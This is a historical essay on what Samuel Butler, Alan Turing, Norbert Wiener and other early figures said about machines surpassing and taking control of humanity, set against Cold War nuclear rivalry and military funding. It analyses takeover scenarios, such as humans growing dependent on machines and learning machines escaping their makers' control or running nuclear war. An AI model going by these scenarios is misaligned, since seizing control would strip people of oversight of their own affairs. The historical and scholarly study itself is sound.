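# What early AI researchers said about machines succeeding humanity, and about nuclear war and great-power rivalry

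## Machines as the next stage of evolution, and the Cold War setting of early AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) took shape as a field of research in the mid-1950s, and several of the people who founded it, or whose earlier work led to it, expected machines to overtake humans. Alan Turing told British audiences so in the early 1950s. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about it in the 1960s, and Marvin Minsky and Edward Fredkin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spoke about it in the 1970s. Some dreaded the prospect, others welcomed it, and a few called it the next stage of evolution.

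Early AI researchers worked during the Cold War, often with military funding, and many of them spoke publicly about nuclear war or the Soviet Union. But a researcher could draw Air Force funds, fear a nuclear war and expect machines to succeed humanity without connecting these things, so the connection needs evidence in each case.

Here, the *successor view* is the claim that intelligent machines will follow humans as the leading form of intelligence on Earth, whether or not the speaker welcomes that prospect. *Takeover* means that machines come to control human affairs, with or without human consent.

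### Samuel Butler's mechanical kingdom

The successor view is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English writer, went to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep and read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* there soon after it came out. In December 1862 he published a dialogue on natural selection in a Christchurch newspaper. According to the editor of Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Darwin came across the dialogue and tried to get an English magazine to reprint it, praising its "clear and accurate" account of his theory.

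Six months after the dialogue, on 13 June 1863, The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler opens by contrasting machinery, which had gone from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, with plants and animals, which had hardly changed. He proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, which had followed the animal kingdom as animals had followed plants.

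Darwin's theory requires selection, in which some variants survive and reproduce and others die out. Butler thought machines were selected for their usefulness to people, who copy the devices that serve them well and drop the rest. For example, he thought the pocket watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive clocks to extinction. Some machines also kept parts that no longer had a use, like the rudimentary organs that mark an animal's ancestry. Because people choose which machines to copy, this process is closer to pigeon breeding than to natural selection.

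Butler then asked what creature would follow man in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that people were giving machines more power every day, along with the ability to regulate themselves, which would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Humans would eventually become the inferior race, and would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The machines would treat humans kindly, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler left open whether machines might someday reproduce unaided. In the last paragraphs he called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had already begun.

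If machines survive only by being useful, it is hard to see how they could become masters. Butler took up this objection in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The narrator translates the treatise that led to the destruction, whose fictional author argues that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master" because people depend on machines. Without tools and the knowledge of how to make them, he claims, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. People also compete, so anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind those who improve theirs. Machines can therefore gain power without wanting it, because each person has sensible reasons to hand it over.

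The treatise answers other objections too:

- Machines are not conscious. But the Earth was once a hot ball without any consciousness on it, and consciousness came.
- Machines cannot reproduce. But red clover cannot either without the bumblebee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. People could be the machines' bees.
- Machines have no will. But an engine driver also acts as outside influences make him act, among them his need for food and warmth.

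Some of the treatise-writer's countrymen accept that machines will rule. They say the change is unlikely to come within ten thousand years, will be too gradual to hurt anyone, and will let people live better. He offers no counterargument, saying only that he has nothing in common with people who argue this way and that he is horrified by the thought of his race being "superseded or surpassed". A rival author in the novel rejects the prediction that machines will rule. He regards them as detachable limbs of the human body, so progress in machinery is progress in human evolution. He loses the debate, and the country destroys everything invented in the previous 271 years, after which civil wars follow.

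How far Butler meant any of this is uncertain. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the idea that machines would supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed "for mere fun". He had wanted to show how plausible a bad analogy can look, and his hidden target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, a classic of theology. But he had a reason to disclaim the theory, since some critics had taken the chapters for mockery of Darwin and he was anxious to correct them. He had also rewritten the argument twice in nine years, which may suggest he took it seriously, though a satirist might have done the same. The safest reading is that Butler worked out the successor view in detail without claiming to believe it. Modern readers often miss this. The Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* presents the 1863 letter as a prediction of hostile creatures,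 although Butler had described contented machines that look after their human livestock.

### From Butler to 1945

Turing later cited *Erewhon* by name, but by then the idea had many sources besides Butler. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin traced it through some ninety years of essays, plays and magazine fiction, most of it in English. They found that the fear of displacement by machines was the most prominent theme, and that most of the writers thought the process inevitable. Only the Czech playwright Karel Čapek gave much attention to how people might control it. In his *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that brought the word "robot" into English, the robots rise against their makers but cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula, which is all the besieged humans have to bargain with.

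Two works from around 1930 come close to the idea as the founders of AI would later state it. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected people to replace their body parts with artificial ones, and wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end". The successors he imagined were still human in origin. Bernal thought people would also create artificial life, but would keep it as an aid to human activity and let it evolve freely only in experiments. He also thought humanity might split in two, with one branch becoming mechanical and the other staying as it was.

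The American editor John W. Campbell went further in his story *The Last Evolution* (1932). Humans and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a better machine to meet the attack, which designs a better one in turn, until the last of the series drives the invaders off. By then no human is alive. The last two humans had consoled themselves that this was the end of man but "not the end of evolution". Taylor and Dorin see such stories of self-designing machines as forerunners of the idea that each advance in machines would help produce the next, which Good presented as a serious argument in the 1960s.

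### Surpassing, controlling, and whether it would be good

Statements about machine succession often conflate three claims that need separate support: that machines will surpass people, that they will take control, and that this would be good.

A machine can surpass people without ruling them. In Campbell's story, the machines are far ahead of humans but never overthrow anyone, and they inherit the Earth because an enemy has killed the other heirs. By contrast, Butler's steam engines had no intellect, but his treatise-writer thought they already held people in bondage because people could not live without them. So evidence that a computer will one day outthink a professor is not in itself evidence of a takeover, and a society might lose control of its affairs to quite stupid machines.

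No forecast can settle whether succession would be good. The treatise-writer in *Erewhon* and his complacent countrymen agree on nearly every fact about the future but disagree about whether to mind. Words like "successor" and "next stage of evolution" blur the difference between predicting succession and welcoming it, because they sound like praise. Evolution in Darwin's sense has no direction that anyone is obliged to approve of. A person who calls machines the next stage may be boasting, mourning, or only describing, so readers have to judge his attitude from what else he said.

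### The Cold War and the money for computing

In his 1953 story *Second Variety*, the American writer Philip K. Dick combined machine succession with a war between East and West. In the story, which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, the Western side builds killer robots to reverse the course of the war. The robots repair, manufacture and finally redesign themselves, until one character wonders whether they are "the race to come after man". Science fiction readers could therefore have encountered the two subjects together, at a time when they had reason to fear such a war. The story does not show whether scientists also connected the two.

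The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, and for four years it was the only country with the weapon. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane landed in Alaska with filter papers that had picked up radioactive debris east of Kamchatka. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the debris could only have come from an atomic explosion, so the Soviet Union now had the bomb too. In November 1952 the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, which was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear weapon the following August. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America.

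The two powers came closest to war in October 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Afterwards they sought limits on nuclear weapons. A 1963 treaty ended their nuclear tests above ground and under water, and a 1972 agreement capped their long-range missile launchers. This easing of tensions, known as détente, was over by the end of 1979, when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Similar remarks about the Soviet Union from 1950 and 1975 were therefore made in very different circumstances.

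The Soviet bomb led directly to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Air Force. A *SAGE Talk Transcript* from the period explains that the system was needed because fast bombers in a mass raid could arrive before the defenders had worked out their tracks. SAGE's computers took in radar data and displayed the aircraft on a screen, and an operator pointed a light gun at each one to give it an identification number. According to MITRE, a company that grew out of the project, the engineer Jay Forrester persuaded the physicist George Valley that MIT's experimental Whirlwind computer could demonstrate this kind of real-time analysis.

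SAGE was enormous for its day. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a student thesis on how MIT won over the commanders, describes a final design of 24 direction centres, each with two huge computers and close to half a million lines of code. Valley joked that anyone who thought SAGE won acceptance "because of its excellence alone" would probably buy the Brooklyn Bridge. By the time the whole system was operating in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out. Its effect on computing lasted longer. It influenced the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, according to Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*, and the young Fredkin worked on it while in the Air Force.

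RAND, in Santa Monica, California, began in 1946 as an Air Force project inside an aircraft company and became an independent non-profit institute in 1948. Its staff studied bombing, air defence and nuclear strategy, often using game theory. This work required a lot of calculation, and RAND built its own computer in the early 1950s. It employed mathematicians and social scientists alongside engineers, which made it an unusually good place to ask whether a computer could do more than arithmetic.

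The Defense Department set up ARPA, its Advanced Research Projects Agency, in February 1958, four months after Sputnik. Licklider took charge of the agency's new computing office in October 1962. *The Cold War Blank Check*, an online history by KubeDojo, gives "command and control" as the official reason for the spending. Commanders would need computers to make decisions, and this rationale allowed ARPA to pay for shared computers, theorem-proving programs or machine vision. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, credits much of AI's growth in the 1960s to the freedom the agency gave researchers. She also writes that the struggle for military supremacy over the Soviets "was good for AI". That freedom shrank after 1970, when defeat in Vietnam made Congress and the public question defence research.

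Military money also supported computing outside AI. Federal funds paid for most of the early digital computers in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and an American who wanted to use a large computer in the 1950s had few alternatives to a federally funded one. A defence contract is therefore weak evidence of its holder's opinions, though it shows who paid and what the payer hoped to get. A researcher who was free to choose the work might have shared the Pentagon's view of the Soviet Union, opposed it, or given it no thought.

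### Papers, broadcasts, interviews and recollections

The best evidence of the researchers' opinions is what they said themselves, but the surviving record is uneven. Published papers and lectures are the most reliable sources because they are dated, the author approved the wording, and they usually show the reasoning. However, authors put their boldest forecasts in the opening or closing paragraphs, where nobody asks for proof, and forecasts in funding proposals are also meant to persuade the funder.

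Radio and television talks come next. A surviving script shows what the speaker planned to say, and a recording shows what he actually said. But he was addressing people who knew nothing about computers, sometimes while debating an opponent whose job was to provoke him, and a joke or simplification can look like a considered view in print.

Magazine interviews need more caution. The journalist chose the questions and quotations and may have tidied the wording, and the most startling sentences are the most likely to survive editing. A quotation is more credible if the speaker said something similar elsewhere in his own words. If he later denied it, the date of the denial matters, because people have more reason to disown a forecast after it has failed.

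Recollections are the weakest evidence for what someone believed at the time, though they may be the only evidence for a private conversation. In 1901, for example, Butler, aged 65, recalled that his second newspaper article on machines had appeared "shortly after" the first. If he meant *Lucubratio Ebria*, the piece that treats machines as limbs, he was wrong by two years, since Taylor and Dorin date it to July 1865. But when Primrose (1960), in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, asked The Press about the missing article, the newspaper pointed to a letter of September 1863, which would make Butler right. Butler had nothing at stake in the date, but a scientist who looks back on the Cold War after it has ended has much more at stake, since he knows which fears came true and which of his old opinions have become embarrassing.

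Silence is even harder to interpret, because some of these men held security clearances and may have put their views on a Soviet attack in reports they could not publish.

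## Alan Turing on machines taking control

Around 1951 the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) told radio audiences that machines might come to think better than people, and in one talk he added that they would at some stage take control. He had been making related remarks since 1947.

Turing had helped invent the machines he was talking about. In 1936 he described a universal machine, an imaginary device that could carry out any calculation, given the right instructions. The modern computer is based on this idea, according to Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004). Turing spent the war breaking German naval codes. In 1945 he joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government laboratory in London, to design a computer, and in 1948 he moved to the University of Manchester, where the mathematician Max Newman had started another computer project.

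### Masters, servants and rivals, 1947–1950

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the computer that the National Physical Laboratory was planning. Its users, he said, would divide into masters, who worked out its instructions, and servants, who fed it with punched cards. In time the machine would do both jobs. Instruments could replace the servants by reading data directly. The masters would be replaced too, because once a technique became routine, somebody could write it down as a table of instructions for the machine to follow. Turing suspected that the masters would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He called this resistance to the machines "a very real danger".

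Turing discussed objections to thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. The first was an unwillingness to admit that humanity could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought intellectuals felt this as much as anyone and had more to lose. He wrote that everyone who admitted the possibility agreed it would be very disagreeable, as it would be if another animal species overtook us. The second was the religious belief that building such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. Turing called both objections "purely emotional" and did not try to refute them. He thought building the machines would probably do more to change people's minds than any argument.

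The report also describes an early scheme for a machine that learns. A teacher could send the machine signals that worked like pleasure and pain. Pleasure signals tended to fix whatever the machine was doing, while pain signals broke up fixed habits and left them open to random change.

The public first heard these ideas after a lecture in June 1949, in which Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, argued that no machine could equal a mind until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. The Times asked Turing for a reply. He saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He included sonnets, although he thought another machine would be the better judge of a sonnet written by a machine. He also told the newspaper that the Manchester researchers would find out how far the machine could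 think for itself. This was not the laboratory's official purpose, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, and neither Newman nor the engineer F. C. Williams would have said it.

In his best-known paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to decide which is which. Turing also went through the objections again. The fear of having rivals became the "Heads in the Sand" objection: the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope that there cannot be any. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

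The paper also proposed a way to build such a machine. Turing suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult mind. He compared the process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponded to heredity, changes to it corresponded to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponded to natural selection. He expected this to go faster than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter does not have to wait for the unfit to die. Butler's machines had also evolved through human choice, but Turing was proposing a method for engineers. He also thought a machine might soon help to write its own programs and improve them by observing the results.

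### "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"

Turing's one statement about machines taking control comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c.1951), a talk he gave on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. A guest spoke and a panel then discussed the talk. The regular panellists included Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, so Turing had reason to put his case provocatively.

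Turing spent much of the talk defending the possibility of thinking machines. One objection came from mathematical logic, where Kurt Gödel and others had shown that a machine that follows fixed rules and never errs must leave some questions unanswered. According to the objection, a human mathematician can always look for a new method. Turing replied that mathematicians who try new methods also make mistakes, and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

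He then assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible and asked what would follow from building them. He expected great opposition, unless people had become much more tolerant since Galileo's day. Some of it would come from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. They would probably be wrong about that, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. From there he went on to control in a few short steps:

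1. Once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".
2. The machines would not die.
3. They could talk to each other and so sharpen their wits.
4. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing did not explain why it matters that machines do not die, but his earlier work suggests a reason. In 1948 he observed that a person's education may take twenty years or more. Every human generation has to start that education again, while an immortal machine could keep adding to what it knew. A child machine needs a human teacher, who can pass on only what humans know, but machines that converse could go on teaching one another after they had learned all of that.

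Turing wrote "therefore" before predicting that machines would take control, but these steps support only the claim that machines would surpass people. For the prediction of control, he relied on Butler's argument that people gradually come to depend on machines. If Turing meant his reference to Butler's novel literally, he was predicting a gradual transfer of power, not a revolt. But "in the way that is mentioned" is a loose phrase, and he may only have wanted to remind listeners of a book they knew.

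The passage also gives no date or probability. Turing did not say whether the outcome would be good or bad, or what anyone should do about it.

### The pig, the rat and the next millennium

The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, aired on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's channel for serious music and talks. It was part of a series of talks by five British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that no recording survives, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's own script do. Turing disagreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had opened the series by assuring listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly".

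Turing's main argument was that a digital computer, given a suitable program, can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer can imitate it too. He agreed that a computer does only what people order it to do, but denied that people always know what their orders will lead to. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

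Near the end, Turing said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do ..." Even if people could keep machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

He then compared the machines to pigs and rats. Turing thought hardly anyone would dispute that either animal could in theory become more intelligent than humans and supersede them. Nobody worries about this, because people have lived with pigs and rats for a very long time without seeing them get much cleverer, and they assume that any such change would take several million years. The comparison implies that human supremacy is not guaranteed, and that anyone who accepts this about rats has no general reason to deny it about machines. Turing called the danger from machines "much closer", and said that if it came at all it would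 almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

Turing's phrase "the next millennium" sounds odd beside his other forecasts. He may have meant the next thousand years or the calendar millennium that began in 2001, but either way he was giving an outer limit, not a best guess. He was sure only that if machines took control, they would do so within that time, and he did not say how likely this was. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it was certainly something that could cause anxiety.

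### His dates side by side

Turing gave dates for several different events, and people often run them together.

| When he said it | What he forecast | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The average interrogator in the imitation game identifies the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | In about fifty years |
| 1950 | Educated people speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them | End of the century |
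| May 1951 | Typed answers make it extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine is replying | Probably by the end of the century |
| May 1951 | Machines surpass human intelligence | If ever, almost certainly within the next millennium |
| About 1951 | Machines take control | "At some stage" |
| January 1952 | A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | At least 100 years |

Turing's most precise forecast is the one he made in 1950 for the imitation game. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* lists its numbers, which include a storage capacity of 10⁹ bits, or about 125 megabytes. That was enormous in 1951, when Williams, speaking in the same BBC series as Turing, said that a computer designer had to provide storage for about half a million digits, about 1/2,000 as much. Turing's forecast of the machine's behaviour was more modest. Random guessing would be right half the time,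 so an interrogator who is right 70% of the time can still tell the difference fairly often. Turing also specified an average interrogator and only five minutes, and he did not call this a pass mark.

The 1952 figure comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?*, a BBC discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. They recorded it on 10 January, and the BBC broadcast it four days later. Turing's mother, Sara, recalled in her memoir *Alan M. Turing* (1959; new edition 2012) that he "vigorously maintained" that machines could be said to think, and that Newman gave him mild support. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing agreed, and said it would be at least a hundred years.

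This answer has led to an argument about what Turing predicted. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. She cites his figure of a hundred years, which he probably didn't improvise, since the speakers were reading from a prepared script. The 1950 forecast doesn't contradict her, because holding out for five minutes against an average interrogator is much easier than holding out against any question Newman could think of. The forecast of May 1951 is harder to reconcile with her view. Turing then thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult" to tell the machine from a man, which sounds a lot like passing. He may have become more cautious over the next eight months, or he may have pictured a tougher questioner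 in 1952.

None of these dates is for machines taking control. To get that date, a reader has to take Turing's date for a machine that can converse like a person, either about 2000 or after 2052, and add the short time he thought machines would then need to overtake us. The result, which Turing never worked out in public, is much earlier than the end of a millennium.

### Was he joking?

Commentators disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remarks on takeover. Copeland, who edited both talks, called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". Proudfoot argued in 2015 that Turing was responding with "gentle mockery" to people who feared runaway machines, but she also saw a "serious edge" to his response and thought he seemed almost to welcome the lesson in humility. The Turing scholar Gonçalves agrees that the talks are ironic but reads them as satire of intellectuals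 who used their supposed superiority to hold on to power. He argues that Turing hoped machines would surpass these people and turn them into ordinary citizens, so that power would spread more evenly.

Some of Turing's remarks were plainly humorous, including the picture of humanity defending its supremacy by reaching for the power switch and the one about the clever pig. In 1949 the British Medical Journal supposed that he did not mean his remark about sonnets to be taken too seriously. But Turing's joking is poor evidence that he did not believe what he was saying. Denis Williams, who knew him at King's College, Cambridge, remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". A BBC producer who met him in 1950 found him reluctant to talk along the lines of his paper and suspected that hostile reactions had made him cautious. If so, he may have presented serious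 opinions as jokes out of caution.

Proudfoot's reading is hard to reconcile with what Turing said next in the May 1951 talk. He told his listeners that the danger could reasonably cause anxiety, which he would not have said if he thought the alarm was silly. He added that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human quality that no machine could ever imitate, but said he could offer none because he believed there were no such limits. In 1948 and 1950 he had ridiculed the argument that thinking machines cannot exist because it would be dreadful if they did, but he could ridicule that argument and still think the fear itself was sensible.

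Gonçalves has more support on the question of whom Turing was targeting. Turing raised the self-interest of intellectuals in 1947, 1948 and 1950, and again in the *Heretical Theory* talk, which is too often for a passing joke. The May talk fits less well, because there he said that we should feel humbled "as a species", which includes everyone, not only intellectuals. Turing also did not say in any of these texts that machines would distribute power among people. If machines took control, ordinary people would have no more say than intellectuals. Gonçalves also relies on Turing's phrase "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams" in the 1950 paper, but Turing was referring to a technical possibility, machines that help to revise their own programs.

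Turing probably did seriously expect machines to surpass people, enjoyed how much this annoyed his colleagues, and had not thought very hard about what would happen afterwards. His remark about machines taking control deserves less weight than his claim that they would overtake us, because he made it only once, after an assumption for the sake of argument, and relied on a satirical novel for the crucial step. It is unclear whether he welcomed the prospect. He was willing to state a preference in the May talk, where he hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers, but he expressed none about machines taking control.

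### The bomb and the Manchester computer

Turing gave his talks while Britain was building its first atomic bomb. According to Jones, outside projects could use the Manchester computer that Turing used, and the bomb project did. This work changed the machine's purpose. *Manchester bees spiders and ants* recounts that Newman and the physicist Patrick Blackett had wanted a computer for automated reasoning, but the bomb projects needed large, repetitive calculations. Newman seems to have accepted the change, but Blackett was unhappy about it, perhaps because he opposed atomic weapons.

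There is no comparable evidence of what Turing felt. According to the University of Manchester, he wrote the first programming manual for the Ferranti Mark 1, the commercial version of the computer, but had withdrawn from active work on the project by 1951. The Ferranti Mark 1 reached the university in February of that year, and he used the computer to model the growth of living things until he died. The manual would have helped anyone programming the machine, including people doing calculations for a bomb, but writing it doesn't show whether he approved of that use.

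A story linking Turing more directly to the atomic bomb is too poorly supported to rely on. Lord Halsbury, who had headed the public corporation that backed British computing, wrote in 1971 that Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann had met during the war, and that he believed both were then working on the mathematics of the bomb. Halsbury could not remember where he had heard this, and Turing's known war work was codebreaking.

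Turing used war and atomic physics as comparisons in his writing on machines. In the May 1951 talk he likened ordinary computing to planning a military operation, because in both cases people want as little doubt as possible about what will happen. In the 1950 paper he compared a mind to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most minds were like the small pile, because an idea put into them produces less than one idea in reply. A few produce a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He was writing five years after Hiroshima, but he used the comparison to ask about creativity and drew no conclusion about weapons.

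Turing did not connect the rise of machines with nuclear war or rivalry between states in any of his talks and papers on thinking machines. He did not suggest that governments would race to build such machines, or that the machines might make war more or less likely. But he may have had opinions on these matters. His codebreaking was still a state secret, so he was used to keeping quiet about government work, and he died in June 1954, at the age of 41.

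Turing's critics, rather than Turing himself, brought politics into the debate. In the 1949 lecture that started the quarrel over sonnets, Jefferson warned that the idea of thinking machines "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and erodes religious belief. British listeners at the time could easily have taken the "political dogmas" to mean communism. A few days later Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to The Times urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. He wrote that even "our dialectical materialists", meaning Marxists, would have to guard themselves against hostile machines as the Erewhonians had. He also asked how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions.

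## Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann on machines and nuclear war

Turing did not link thinking machines to weapons, at least in public. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) of MIT and John von Neumann (1903–1957) of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton wrote about both. Both mathematicians worked for the American military during the Second World War and compared computers with the brain soon afterwards. But Wiener then refused to help build weapons, while von Neumann became one of the government's chief advisers on them and favoured attacking the Soviet Union first.

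### "A Scientist Rebels"

Wiener's ideas about machines came out of a weapons problem. An anti-aircraft shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gunner has to aim where the bomber will be. Wiener tried to build a device to predict this from the plane's recent path. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of much else in human thought and behaviour. In 1948 he named the wider subject cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and uses them to correct itself, as a person does when reaching for a cup.

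After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused in an open letter, which the Atlantic Monthly published in January 1947, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. Wiener wrote in the letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that giving out scientific information was innocent. He said the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He also thought that owning them would endanger Americans by encouraging "the tragic insolence of the military mind".

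Wiener knew his position was awkward, because he was withholding information himself while complaining in the same letter that military secrecy, if it continued in peacetime, would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He answered that he would not accept censorship in which he had no part. He admitted that his refusal was only a formal protest, because the researcher could get the paper from the government. But he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

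In *Pure Science*, an article for a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use. He thought critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had the stronger argument.

The letter's bigger weakness was that it did not address deterrence. Wiener wrote that he could not conceive of guided missiles protecting anyone in the United States, but a country can use missiles to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence may be immoral or unreliable, but Wiener rejected missiles because they protect nobody, so he needed to explain why deterrence would fail. He did not mention the Soviet Union or thinking machines in the letter, although a guided missile steers by feedback and was therefore an application of the ideas he was about to publish.

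### Dubarle's governing machine

In December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper Le Monde. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information about a whole population, calculate how people were likely to behave, and identify the policy that would get the state the result it wanted. Politics would become a game in which the state was by far the best-informed player. Dubarle saw the appeal of a more orderly world but feared a tyranny worse than anything Hobbes had described.

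Wiener discussed the review in "Some Communication Machines and Their Future", a chapter of his popular book on cybernetics, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He worried that a few people might use such a machine to control everyone else. He did not expect the machine itself to seize control, because it was far too crude to have purposes of its own. Leaders might not even need the machine, since they could govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought policymakers on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this.

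In Dubarle's state, some people use the machine to rule others, whereas in Butler's *Erewhon* the machines themselves gain power over everyone. Wiener was making a political argument against concentrated power, and no improvement in the machine's design would have answered it.

Wiener had been more alarmed about machines themselves in 1949, when The New York Times invited him to write about the coming machine age. dusan (2013), in *Norbert Wiener*, recounts that the newspaper's Sunday editor asked for a rewrite and then never printed the article, which a researcher found in the MIT archives in 2012. In a passage that Vice quotes, Wiener warned that every degree of independence people gave to machines that learn from experience was a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes". He wrote that the genie would not willingly return to its bottle, and that nobody had reason to expect it to be well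 disposed to us. People could be humble and live well with the machines, he argued, or they could "be arrogant and die".

By 1952 Wiener sounded calmer. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who later reviewed a paper Wiener wrote that year, quotes him in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) as saying that machines were at a much lower level of organisation than people. Wiener said their dangers did not come from an independent will and were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He even thought the age of the machine could bring great prosperity and culture, if people put human beings ahead of their means of production.

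These statements conflict less than they seem to, because in 1949 Wiener was discussing what would happen if people built machines that learned, while in 1950 and 1952 he was mostly describing existing machines. By the end of the 1950s, an IBM computer had learned to play checkers well enough to beat its programmer.

### The 1960 argument, step by step

Wiener made his most careful argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that the case for Butler's prediction that machines might take control had become stronger, because the machines of Butler's day had only power, while modern ones also had some capacity to think and communicate. He disagreed with the many people who dismissed the prediction because they believed that nothing can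 come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that its makers could therefore always step in and change its policy.

Wiener's first point was that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but their criticism may come too late to prevent damage. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it, even though his brakes work. The argument does not require the machine to be more intelligent than its makers.

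The second point was about learning, and here he used game-playing programs. The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board. If the features are f₁, f₂ and so on, and the programmer gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the score is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

and the program plays the move with the highest score. Because the weights are fixed, an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it again. A learning program stops from time to time and looks back over the games it has played, to find the weights that would best have matched wins rather than losses. It then plays on with the new weights, and the old trick may fail.

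Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, checkers programs of this kind could beat the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because they used the same strategy throughout the game. He concluded that the programs had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is true only in the narrow sense that the programmer could not predict the moves. He could still switch the computer off, and the program could do nothing except play checkers.

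Wiener saw danger in putting such a machine in charge of something more important, such as nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to program "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war", and that automata which did not learn were probably already in use there. A learning machine could not get enough experience of real nuclear war, because humanity would probably be dead before it had finished learning. Weapons would also change too fast for old experience to be useful. The programmers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, as armies train their officers.

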